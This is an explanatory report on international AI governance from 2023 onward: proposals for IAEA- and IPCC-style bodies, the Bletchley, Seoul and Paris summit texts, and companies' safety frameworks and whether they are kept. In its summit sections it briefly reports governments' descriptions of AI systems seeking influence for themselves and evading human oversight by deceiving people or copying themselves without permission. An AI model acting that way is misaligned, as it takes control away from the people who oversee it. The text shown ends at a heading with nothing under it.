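# The international bodies and treaties proposed for AI in 2023, and what became of them

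## What was proposed in 2023

In 2023, company founders, scholars and the United Nations (UN) Secretary-General called for new international institutions to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Little international governance of AI existed before then. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had a set of AI principles. UNESCO, the UN agency for education and science, had recommendations on ethics, and standards bodies had begun to write technical norms. Hardly anyone checked whether developers followed any of these. The calls for new institutions followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, which reached 100 million users in two months.

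The 2023 proposals took most of their designs from two existing bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate science for governments and does no research of its own. Neither idea was new. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 call for an intergovernmental panel on AI and an April 2023 article in *The Economist* in which Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called for an international agency. In May 2023, AI developers joined these calls.

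### OpenAI's inspectorate

On 22 May 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post on the company's website about AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They suggested more research on how to make such a system safe, which they called an open question, and made two institutional proposals.

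OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" first called for some coordination among the leading developers and suggested two ways to achieve it. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit how much capability at the frontier grew each year. The post gave no figure for the limit and no way to measure capability.

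The OpenAI founders' proposal for an inspectorate was more definite. They wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". This international authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the computing power used to train or run AI). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict how widely developers deployed a system and dictate how securely they kept it. The founders thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. They expected companies to adopt parts of the regime voluntarily first, then individual countries to enforce it, and the agency to come last.

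The founders limited these wide powers to a narrow class of systems. Companies and open-source projects could develop systems below the threshold without licences or audits. The founders judged the risks of the systems of the day to be in line with those of other internet technologies, so the exemption covered everything OpenAI was then selling. The agency would focus on existential risk and leave issues such as what an AI may say to each country. The founders also argued that stopping development altogether would require something close to global surveillance, and that even surveillance might fail.

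### The Secretary-General's support

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the nuclear comparison within weeks. At a June press briefing on online disinformation, a reporter asked him whether the UN should use its power to convene governments on AI. Guterres said he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* (2023). He added that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create such an agency. He liked that the IAEA was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also had some regulatory functions, "even if limited".

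This was much more cautious than OpenAI's list of powers. In the same briefing, Guterres doubted that fixed rules could work in such a fast-moving field, saying that norms set today "will probably be outdated tomorrow". He wanted international law to set a few red lines, such as a ban on weapons that kill without human agency, and codes of conduct and other soft law to cover most other issues.

He returned to the subject on 18 July, when the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and offered three quite different models for it: an inspectorate like the IAEA, a science panel like the IPCC, or a standards body like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel. He did not choose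 between them. His one concrete step was to convene an advisory board, which was to report on the options by the end of the year.

The speech also contains the main objection to the nuclear model. Guterres observed that powerful models were already in public hands, that private companies led the field to an unusual degree, and that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace". The usual reply is that training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which are much harder to hide than software. OpenAI's founders and Ho and colleagues both relied on this point. But Ho and colleagues also cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If so, a fixed compute threshold would miss more and more of the models it was meant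 to cover.

### Suleyman's treaties and the IPAIS proposal

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and was running the start-up Inflection AI by 2023, backed both kinds of institution within three months. In August, he and Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, called for at least three overlapping regimes in *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023). The first would establish facts and advise governments, the second would prevent an all-out arms race, and the third would manage the disruption that AI causes. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI before it's too late* compares the first to the IPCC and the second to arms-control verification, which checks that parties to an agreement are doing what they promised without relying on their word. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the authorities that oversee the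 financial system, would deal with the disruption.

Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, came out in September. It sets out ten steps towards "containment", meaning the ability to keep powerful technologies under human control. The steps begin with technical safety research and audits and widen to businesses, governments and popular movements. In the seventh step, on alliances, Suleyman asks for "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty", which would set limits across borders, and cites earlier treaties as grounds for hope. He also outlines an AI Audit Authority, a dedicated regulator that would monitor developments against objective criteria while avoiding excessive intervention.

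Suleyman's interviews about the book show where he disagreed with OpenAI. Asked which of the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made at the White House should become law, he put audits of scale first, which would require a company to say how large its latest model is. He put second a framework for harmful capabilities, such as coaching people to make biological weapons. He told 80,000 Hours, in *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), that the "obsession with superintelligence" had been a distraction in policy circles, and that officials took the subject seriously when one talked about misuse. An agency that dealt only with superintelligence would have had little to do with the dangers that worried him most.

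His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pressed him on an awkward point. Inflection was planning to train a model with 10 to 100 times the compute behind GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, while its chief executive was writing about the need to buy time. Suleyman answered that a training run of that size was not dangerous in itself and that others would build such models anyway. He told Axios, in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), that his company would welcome government in once its models were 100 times larger than those at the frontier. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.)

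In *AI's Wave*, a review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) called many of the ten steps "deeply naive and unrealistic". They doubted that any conceivable nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent dangerous AI developments. But they allowed that recent regulatory efforts in the European Parliament and the US Congress could count as attempts at the steps on governments and treaties.

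By October Suleyman was asking for much less. On the 19th he and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* in the *Financial Times* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023). They argued that lawmakers did not yet understand what they were being urged to regulate and needed a body that could tell them which models existed, what those models could do and where they might be in three years. Computer scientists, rather than diplomats, would run it. It would do no primary research and propose no policies, which would keep it cheap and free of conflicts of interest.

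The fuller version came eight days later from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, just before the first AI safety summit met in Britain. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, has seven authors. Besides Suleyman, Schmidt and Bremmer they were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president; Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; Philip Zelikow, a historian and former US diplomat; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. They gave the panel seven design principles:

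- Global engagement: experts from around the world take part, so that governments and companies everywhere trust the results.
- Science-led and expert-driven: the panel's analyses rest on evidence and stay independent of opinion and commercial bias.
- Focused: the panel covers safety and security and leaves other questions to other forums.
- Impartial: it protects companies' intellectual property, so that all the major players are willing to share detailed information with it.
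- Minimal entanglement with politics: it avoids acquiring any regulatory or policymaking authority.
- Internationally recognised benchmarks: it improves the existing ways of gathering information and develops standard tests for following progress.
- Independent: it has a stable funding base that leaves its analysts free.

The panel's lack of power was deliberate. Companies have less reason to withhold information from a body that cannot regulate them, and the principle on intellectual property also encourages them to share it. This was a reasonable bet, though two of the people making it ran companies whose models the panel would assess. The proposal gave the panel no remedy if a company declined to share information. According to the *Financial Times* article, the panel would then compile whatever was public.

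The two texts also conflict somewhat. The article rules out primary research, while the Carnegie proposal has the panel help produce metrics where agreed ones are missing, which for AI is research. In the proposal, safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models, are expected to do most of the direct work. It lists long-term funding, international support, the panel's governance and protection from politics as matters for further discussion.

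### Five separate jobs

A body modeled on the IPCC would inform governments, which would break no promise by ignoring its reports. It could begin work as soon as enough governments agreed to receive a report. A body modeled on the IAEA would carry out inspections, so states would first have to accept a rule for it to check against, and they would also have to let outsiders in. Ho and colleagues note that consensus on monitoring is harder to reach when the monitoring is more intrusive.

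"International Institutions for Advanced AI", published in July 2023, was the year's most systematic attempt to set out what an international body might do. Its eleven authors included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper identifies eight functions. Four concern research and its spread: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving others access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper groups these functions into four possible institutions and acknowledges the weaknesses of each.

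A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as IPAIS was meant to do. But there was little research on the risks of advanced AI for it to assess, whereas the latest IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers. Without an established discipline to act as a buffer, experts nominated by states are also more exposed to political pressure. The proposal suggested that a commission with broad political representation might fail to reach consensus at all, and that smaller, less official panels might keep up with the field better.

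An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper describes increasingly intrusive forms of monitoring, from states reporting on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, to an international body reviewing whether each state has adopted and enforces good rules, to inspectors visiting large data centres. Standard-setting is slow, however, and a frontier model is outdated and widely available within a year, so the organisation would have trouble deciding what to cover. States might also decline to join, for fear that rivals would cheat undetected or that inspections would expose their own secrets.

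*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and would not deal with individual firms or projects. A few states would begin by agreeing on minimum standards. The organisation would then check whether each state's own regulation met the standards and whether the state enforced it. Certified states would refuse to import goods that incorporate AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states inputs such as specialised chips. This would give countries outside the scheme a commercial reason to join. Civil aviation offers a precedent, since states close their airspace to flights from countries that lack ICAO certification.

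This scheme is attractive because it gives international standards some force without sending foreign inspectors into laboratories. It would work only if the founding states' markets were large enough for exclusion to hurt, and if customs officers could tell where AI had entered a supply chain. It also leaves a large gap by excluding systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the report, that these systems are left out because they would need a different approach.

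Taken together, the proposals of 2023 contain five jobs that a single name such as "an IAEA for AI" tends to run together.

| Job | What the body does | Who proposed it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Establishes what AI can do and what the risks are | Suleyman and colleagues (IPAIS); Ho and colleagues (Commission) |
| Agree | Brings governments to common positions and standards | Guterres (UN entity); Ho and colleagues (Governance Organization) |
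| Test | Examines models for dangerous capabilities | OpenAI (international authority) |
| Inspect | Checks that developers keep to the rules | OpenAI (international authority); Ho and colleagues (as a possibility) |
| Bind | Puts legal duties on states or penalises those that fall short | Suleyman (treaty); Trager and colleagues (certification) |

A tester examines a model that a developer has handed over, whereas an inspector must also find out whether the developer has withheld anything. Governments can agree without binding themselves, and their agreements usually end in a declaration, a political statement that creates no legal duty. A treaty is legally binding, but only on states that ratify it, which means formally accepting it after signing.

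The proposed joint laboratory, or "CERN for AI", falls outside this scheme because it was meant more to build and study AI than to govern it. It was named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many states run together. OpenAI's founders had suggested a government project of roughly this kind. Ho and colleagues described two versions. An AI Safety Project would have its own compute and access to companies' models, while a Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and share them with countries that lacked them. They saw serious problems with both. Companies might refuse to give outsiders access to their most valuable assets, safety researchers might do better work inside the firms, and a body that spreads powerful general-purpose AI may also spread the means of misuse. The idea kept its supporters. Elliot Jones examined it in *Artificial intelligence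 and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), a collection of essays from Chatham House, a British think tank. The collection's summary lists the hoped-for gains, including pooled computing power, research at some distance from national agendas, and talent drawn away from private laboratories. In June 2024 the laboratory was still a proposal.

### Five questions for any such body

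In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), which had published the IPAIS proposal five months before, judged that the search for a single institutional solution had faded because there were too many problems, the actors were too varied and the geopolitics was too difficult. People still modelled their proposals on existing institutions. In July 2026 the new model was FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Because the work is divided among several bodies, five questions help to establish how much of the 2023 programme each one carries out.

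1. Does it exist? Guterres was right that only states can create an intergovernmental agency, and neither he nor the founders of OpenAI could commit a single government. A body exists in the sense that matters here once it has members and has begun to work.
2. Are the United States and China in it? Ho and colleagues thought it might be important for governance to reach every country, and above all those whose firms are at the frontier. Like-minded states decide faster on their own, but they may then find it harder to bring the others in.
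3. Can it see what companies do not publish? IPAIS depended on firms choosing to share. OpenAI's authority could have demanded access, and a panel that reads only published work will know about a new model when everyone else does.
4. Can it require anything? This may mean requiring a developer to accept an audit, or requiring a state to change its law. IPAIS could have done neither, by design.
5. Is its money secure? Suleyman and colleagues made stable funding a condition of the panel's independence and then left open where the funding would come from. A body that has to ask a few governments or companies for its budget each year has reason to be careful about what it tells them.

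## The Bletchley and Seoul declarations

Governments first sought agreement, which required no new body and very little money. On 1 November 2023, five days after the Carnegie Endowment published the IPAIS proposal, 28 countries and the European Union (EU) endorsed a joint declaration on AI at Bletchley Park in England. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had called the summit. A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced four more documents.

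### How governments write a declaration

Officials in the host government draft a summit declaration, send it to the other delegations some weeks ahead and collect their objections. Negotiators try to settle the wording before the ministers arrive, and the ministers or heads of government then endorse the result without a vote. A country that dislikes a sentence can threaten not to endorse the declaration, so the text tends to move towards what the most reluctant participant will accept, especially if the host badly wants that participant's endorsement.

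Britain followed this pattern. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, described a draft dated 16 October and reported that officials had until 25 October to agree on the wording. Some of the passages they quoted differ from the final text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

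| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| How developers should build AI | AI "must be" safe and human-centric | AI "should be" safe and human-centric |
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities of these AI models" | "the most significant capabilities of these AI models" |
| Rank of misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" from them |
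| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

The word "dangerous" appears four times in the draft passages and nowhere in the final text. More importantly, the draft's description of loss of control included AI systems that might pursue influence for themselves, whereas the final text has only a technical phrase about alignment, meaning whether a system does what people intend. It is not clear which governments asked for these changes. But the final text kept the word "catastrophic", which Sunak had been pressing other countries to accept.

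The Bletchley Declaration is not legally binding, and its wording reflects this. It does not contain the word "shall", which treaties usually use to impose duties. The governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and they qualify their statements with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. A declaration can still be useful because it gives officials in different countries a shared vocabulary, sets a date for the next meeting and lends authority to projects the host wants to start. An official who needs a budget for testing models can also cite a sentence that the head of government has approved.

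### What the countries agreed at Bletchley

The countries counted general-purpose models as frontier AI, along with some narrow systems that could cause harm. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying disinformation. They wrote that the risks were hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understood the models' capabilities. They did not mention superintelligence or human extinction.

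Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for each country to develop its own policies in response, which they expected to differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. This left room for the EU, which according to Milligan and Deutsch wanted any common approach to fit its own AI legislation. Developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they were to meet through testing and openness about their plans. For international work, the countries relied on existing forums and further summits and created no new agency.

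The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration were Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Russia did not sign.

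### How China came to sign

China signed because Britain invited it, and the invitation was controversial. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, criticised him for it. Sunak defended the invitation in a speech at the Royal Society a week before the summit, arguing that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak, 2023). The timing was poor because the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China on 17 October.

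Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China and shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Henshall (2023) reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Wu defended the open release of AI models and said every nation had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, took the second remark as a reference to the chip controls. China endorsed the declaration later that day.

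Beijing's reasons can only be inferred. The text did not require China to change anything, and included passages on developing countries and the digital divide that China could easily support. Some Chinese scientists were also worried about the technology itself, including Andrew Yao, one of the country's best-known computer scientists, who had co-written a 26 October paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel thought that Chinese officials might share such concerns, or that taking part in safety talks might simply give China more time for its own development. He expected little cooperation to follow. Robert Trager, whose certification scheme was among the proposals of 2023, was more hopeful, and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on nuclear non-proliferation in 1968 despite being on bad terms.

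Britain still kept China at some distance, leaving it off the list of "like-minded" participants in the senior meeting on the second day. China's science ministry announced afterwards that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day (The Japan Times, 2023), though he had not appeared in the official handshakes or the group photograph. The Carnegie Endowment later called the invitation a "politically challenging but ultimately correct decision". Judging by the declaration's text, China's presence did little harm and was worth having, because of the first two summits, only Bletchley produced an account of the risks that both the United States and China endorsed.

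### The report and the testing agreement

The second day produced two further agreements. The first grew out of Sunak's attempt to create something like the IPCC. Documents that Britain circulated with its October draft proposed a panel of academics, nominated by the attending countries, to compile an annual report on the science of AI safety. In his Royal Society speech, Sunak cited the IPCC as the inspiration and promised to propose "a truly global expert panel" to publish the report.

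The countries agreed to something smaller. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair a single report, which a group of academics would write before the next summit. The countries' representatives would advise the writers through an Expert Advisory Panel, and Britain would supply the secretariat. The report would summarise existing research and recommend no policies, much as Suleyman and Schmidt had wanted for IPAIS, but the statement did not promise a yearly edition.

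The panel that Britain had suggested as the report's author became its adviser instead. In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), Sunak still presented the plan as the global panel he had proposed. The smaller version was quicker to carry out. The writers had an interim report ready for Seoul in May 2024, and their work continued as the International AI Safety Report. But it depended on one government's money and staff, which the IPAIS proposal was meant to avoid.

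The second agreement concerned testing, and China was not part of it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders tested frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share results with countries where a company would deploy the model, if they could do so securely. *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) records that the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

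Sunak called this a landmark agreement to test models before release, but it gave no government a right of access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to open their systems for such tests had not yet given access to Britain's new AI Safety Institute.

The United States, where most of those developers are based, did not want to leave the testing to Britain. Sunak had announced the world's first safety institute the week before the summit, where Raimondo announced an American one. In Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), a British official said that Washington had given notice of the plan months earlier. But Raimondo also told the summit that "we will compete as nations", even while working together on global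 problems.

### The four Seoul documents

Different groups of governments and companies endorsed the Seoul documents, which press coverage often treats as a single document. The table lists them alongside the Bletchley texts.

| Document | Date | Who endorsed it | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Agreement on a scientific report | 2 November 2023 | The same, plus Mexico | Yes |
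| Statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and AI companies | No |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first | One Chinese company |

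The Seoul Declaration, the leaders' text, came from the same ten countries and the EU as the Bletchley testing agreement. It is the most general of the four Seoul documents. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, supported the creation of safety institutes and took "note" of the companies' commitments, which in diplomatic language is weaker than endorsing them. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration with the two other government documents.

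The same leaders attached a statement on safety institutes, the Seoul Statement of Intent, which expressed a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety. It listed steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together. The institutes formed a network later that year.

The ministers' statement had the most substance. Its 27 countries were the Bletchley group without Brazil, China and Ireland but with Mexico and New Zealand. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Negotiators at Bletchley had reduced the idea of AI escaping control to a phrase about alignment, but the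 ministers described it more concretely. China's absence may have made that easier, although the science had also advanced in the six months since Bletchley.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". But the ministers' statement expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris. According to the release, Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in Seoul and joined the safety discussions. China did not sign any of the three government documents.

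### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google (with Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu is Chinese, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. The list later grew to 20, according to Wilhelm (2025) in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

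Each company made eight promises, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, sets out in full. In shortened form, a company would:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it.
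3. Explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds, including how it will protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model).
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in its ability to do these things.
6. Give people inside the company responsibility for them, with enough resources.
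7. Tell the public how it is carrying out the first six promises, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
8. Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing its models and its safety framework.

The main document companies were to publish was a safety framework containing the thresholds and the procedures around them. Companies without a framework were to publish one before the Paris summit in February 2025.

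Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises. Each company chose its own thresholds, decided whether a model had reached one, and judged whether its precautions were good enough. A company could satisfy the eighth promise by explaining that no outsider took part. If it withheld information from the public under the seventh, it was meant to share more with trusted parties such as its home government, but only as appropriate.

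The first promise left a similar gap, which *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) tries to fill. The paper lists details a company might disclose about a frontier training run, including where the computing clusters are, who owns them, how much compute each has, how they are secured, and which outside bodies will test the model and for how many weeks. The Seoul commitments did not require companies to disclose any of these details, although an inspector would need much of this information.

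### Whether the companies complied

Most of the large developers published a safety framework or something similar. METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, has followed the frameworks since 2024, when only three developers had one, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares their contents. By March 2025, a month after the Paris deadline, METR (2025) had found twelve, and it mentioned similar documents from IBM and Samsung. That is 60 per cent of the 20 signatories, or 70 per cent with the two looser documents. Because METR counted in March, its figures do not show how many companies met the deadline.

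METR looked for four components in each policy: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, limits on how people can use a deployed model, and conditions under which the company would halt its deployment plans. These match the second, third and fourth promises fairly closely. But a company can publish all four and still keep a great deal of discretion.

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied a more demanding review to the frameworks of twelve developers. A company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. The scores were low partly because the standard was strict and partly because the documents were weak. More importantly, the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept them. As of 2026,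 outsiders can see which companies have published a framework and can grade the text, but they generally have no reliable way to confirm that a company follows it.

### Groundwork or substitute

Supporters of the declarations see them as a first stage of regulation. Bengio, quoted by Tech Monitor, called the company commitments "an important step forward" and said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Several participants at Bletchley had already suggested eventually giving voluntary commitments a legal basis. According to the UK government's summary of the summit, some went further and proposed that governments test models early in training and presume powerful ones dangerous until developers prove them safe. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at later summits.

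The safety framework is the best evidence for this view. The Seoul summit turned a practice of three companies into one that governments could expect of every large developer, and lawmakers have since begun to build on it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Such a law is easier to write once companies have accepted the principle and produced examples. It is uncertain how much credit Seoul deserves, since the first frameworks came before the summit and California might have required them anyway.

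Critics think that a declaration lets governments appear to act while they put off legislation. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the Bletchley outcome "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". British policy gave the critics some support. Sunak made it "a point of principle" not to rush to regulate, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand, and his AI minister confirmed during the summit that the government planned no AI bill for the next session of Parliament. In May 2024 Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

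Sunak's argument for understanding the models first was reasonable in 2023, and the report and the institute were sensible ways to do that. Britain could pay for both alone, and both were working within months. The declarations achieved much less where others had to give something up. Developers were slow to hand over their models, and the Seoul ministers' statement includes neither the presumption of danger nor the early testing that participants had raised at Bletchley.

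The case that the declarations led to binding rules between countries is weaker. President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before Bletchley, and the EU was close to finishing its AI Act. The Council of Europe was already negotiating the first international treaty on AI, and the governments at Bletchley only welcomed it.

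## The Paris refusals and the New Delhi summit

Ministers in Seoul had hoped to bring proposals on thresholds for severe risk to the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Paris statement contained no thresholds. China and 57 other states signed it, but the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed a declaration that committed them to much less.

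### A wider agenda

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and invited India to co-chair it. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, while France brought together more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the summit's five topics as AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was not a separate topic. President Emmanuel Macron also wanted to attract investors to France and announced €109 billion in private commitments.

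People who came to Paris to discuss frontier risks largely had to do so outside the summit itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, described in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* how organisations hastily booked hotels around the city for sessions on security threats and companies' safety frameworks. The organisers gave a back room to the first full International AI Safety Report, which had been published about a week earlier.

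Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". The organisers also had a better defence of their agenda. Abhishek Singh and Henri Verdier, the Indian and French officials who led the summit's working group on governance, said that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups had met for seven months to map the whole field. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a map that ranged from technical standards to public policies and included safety frameworks. Most of the countries in Paris had no frontier developer of their own, and it was reasonable for them to care more about jobs, energy and access to AI than about the thresholds that a few foreign companies set. But CSIS judged that the larger attendance made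 consensus much harder.

### What the Paris statement contained

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* lists six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; sustainability; and better coordination of international governance.

The statement included a few concrete steps. Nine countries launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", to support shared data, models and technical help. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and recognised a need for a network of observatories on jobs. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. Governments had agreed to both in the UN's 2024 Global Digital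 Compact.

On safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention frontier AI, loss of control or biological weapons. The word "risks" appears once, in a promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", the reliability of what people read and see. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces a footnote that limits the whole text to civil uses of AI.

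The Canadian Prime Minister's office lists 58 states as signatories, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Six of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are not on the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several Bletchley participants besides the United Kingdom and the United States had refused to sign, but the other four attracted little notice.

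The American and British refusals cannot have been reactions to a late substantive change, because a draft dated 30 January, published by the news site Transformer, is almost identical to the final text. One sentence did change temporarily. In a version of 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, which was the working group's task. In the final text, as in the January draft, they only took note of discussions in other forums.

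### Critics who wanted more on safety

The leaked draft drew criticism before the summit opened. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told *Transformer* that it contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes", and nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it a wasted opportunity to build on Bletchley and Seoul. Another campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

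These critics were right about the text. The French government had acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm at Bletchley and joined the plan to define thresholds in Seoul, but in Paris it neither reported on that plan nor set a new date for it. The critics have a weaker case that a better host could have achieved more, because the new US administration had little interest in a statement about safety.

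### Why the United States refused

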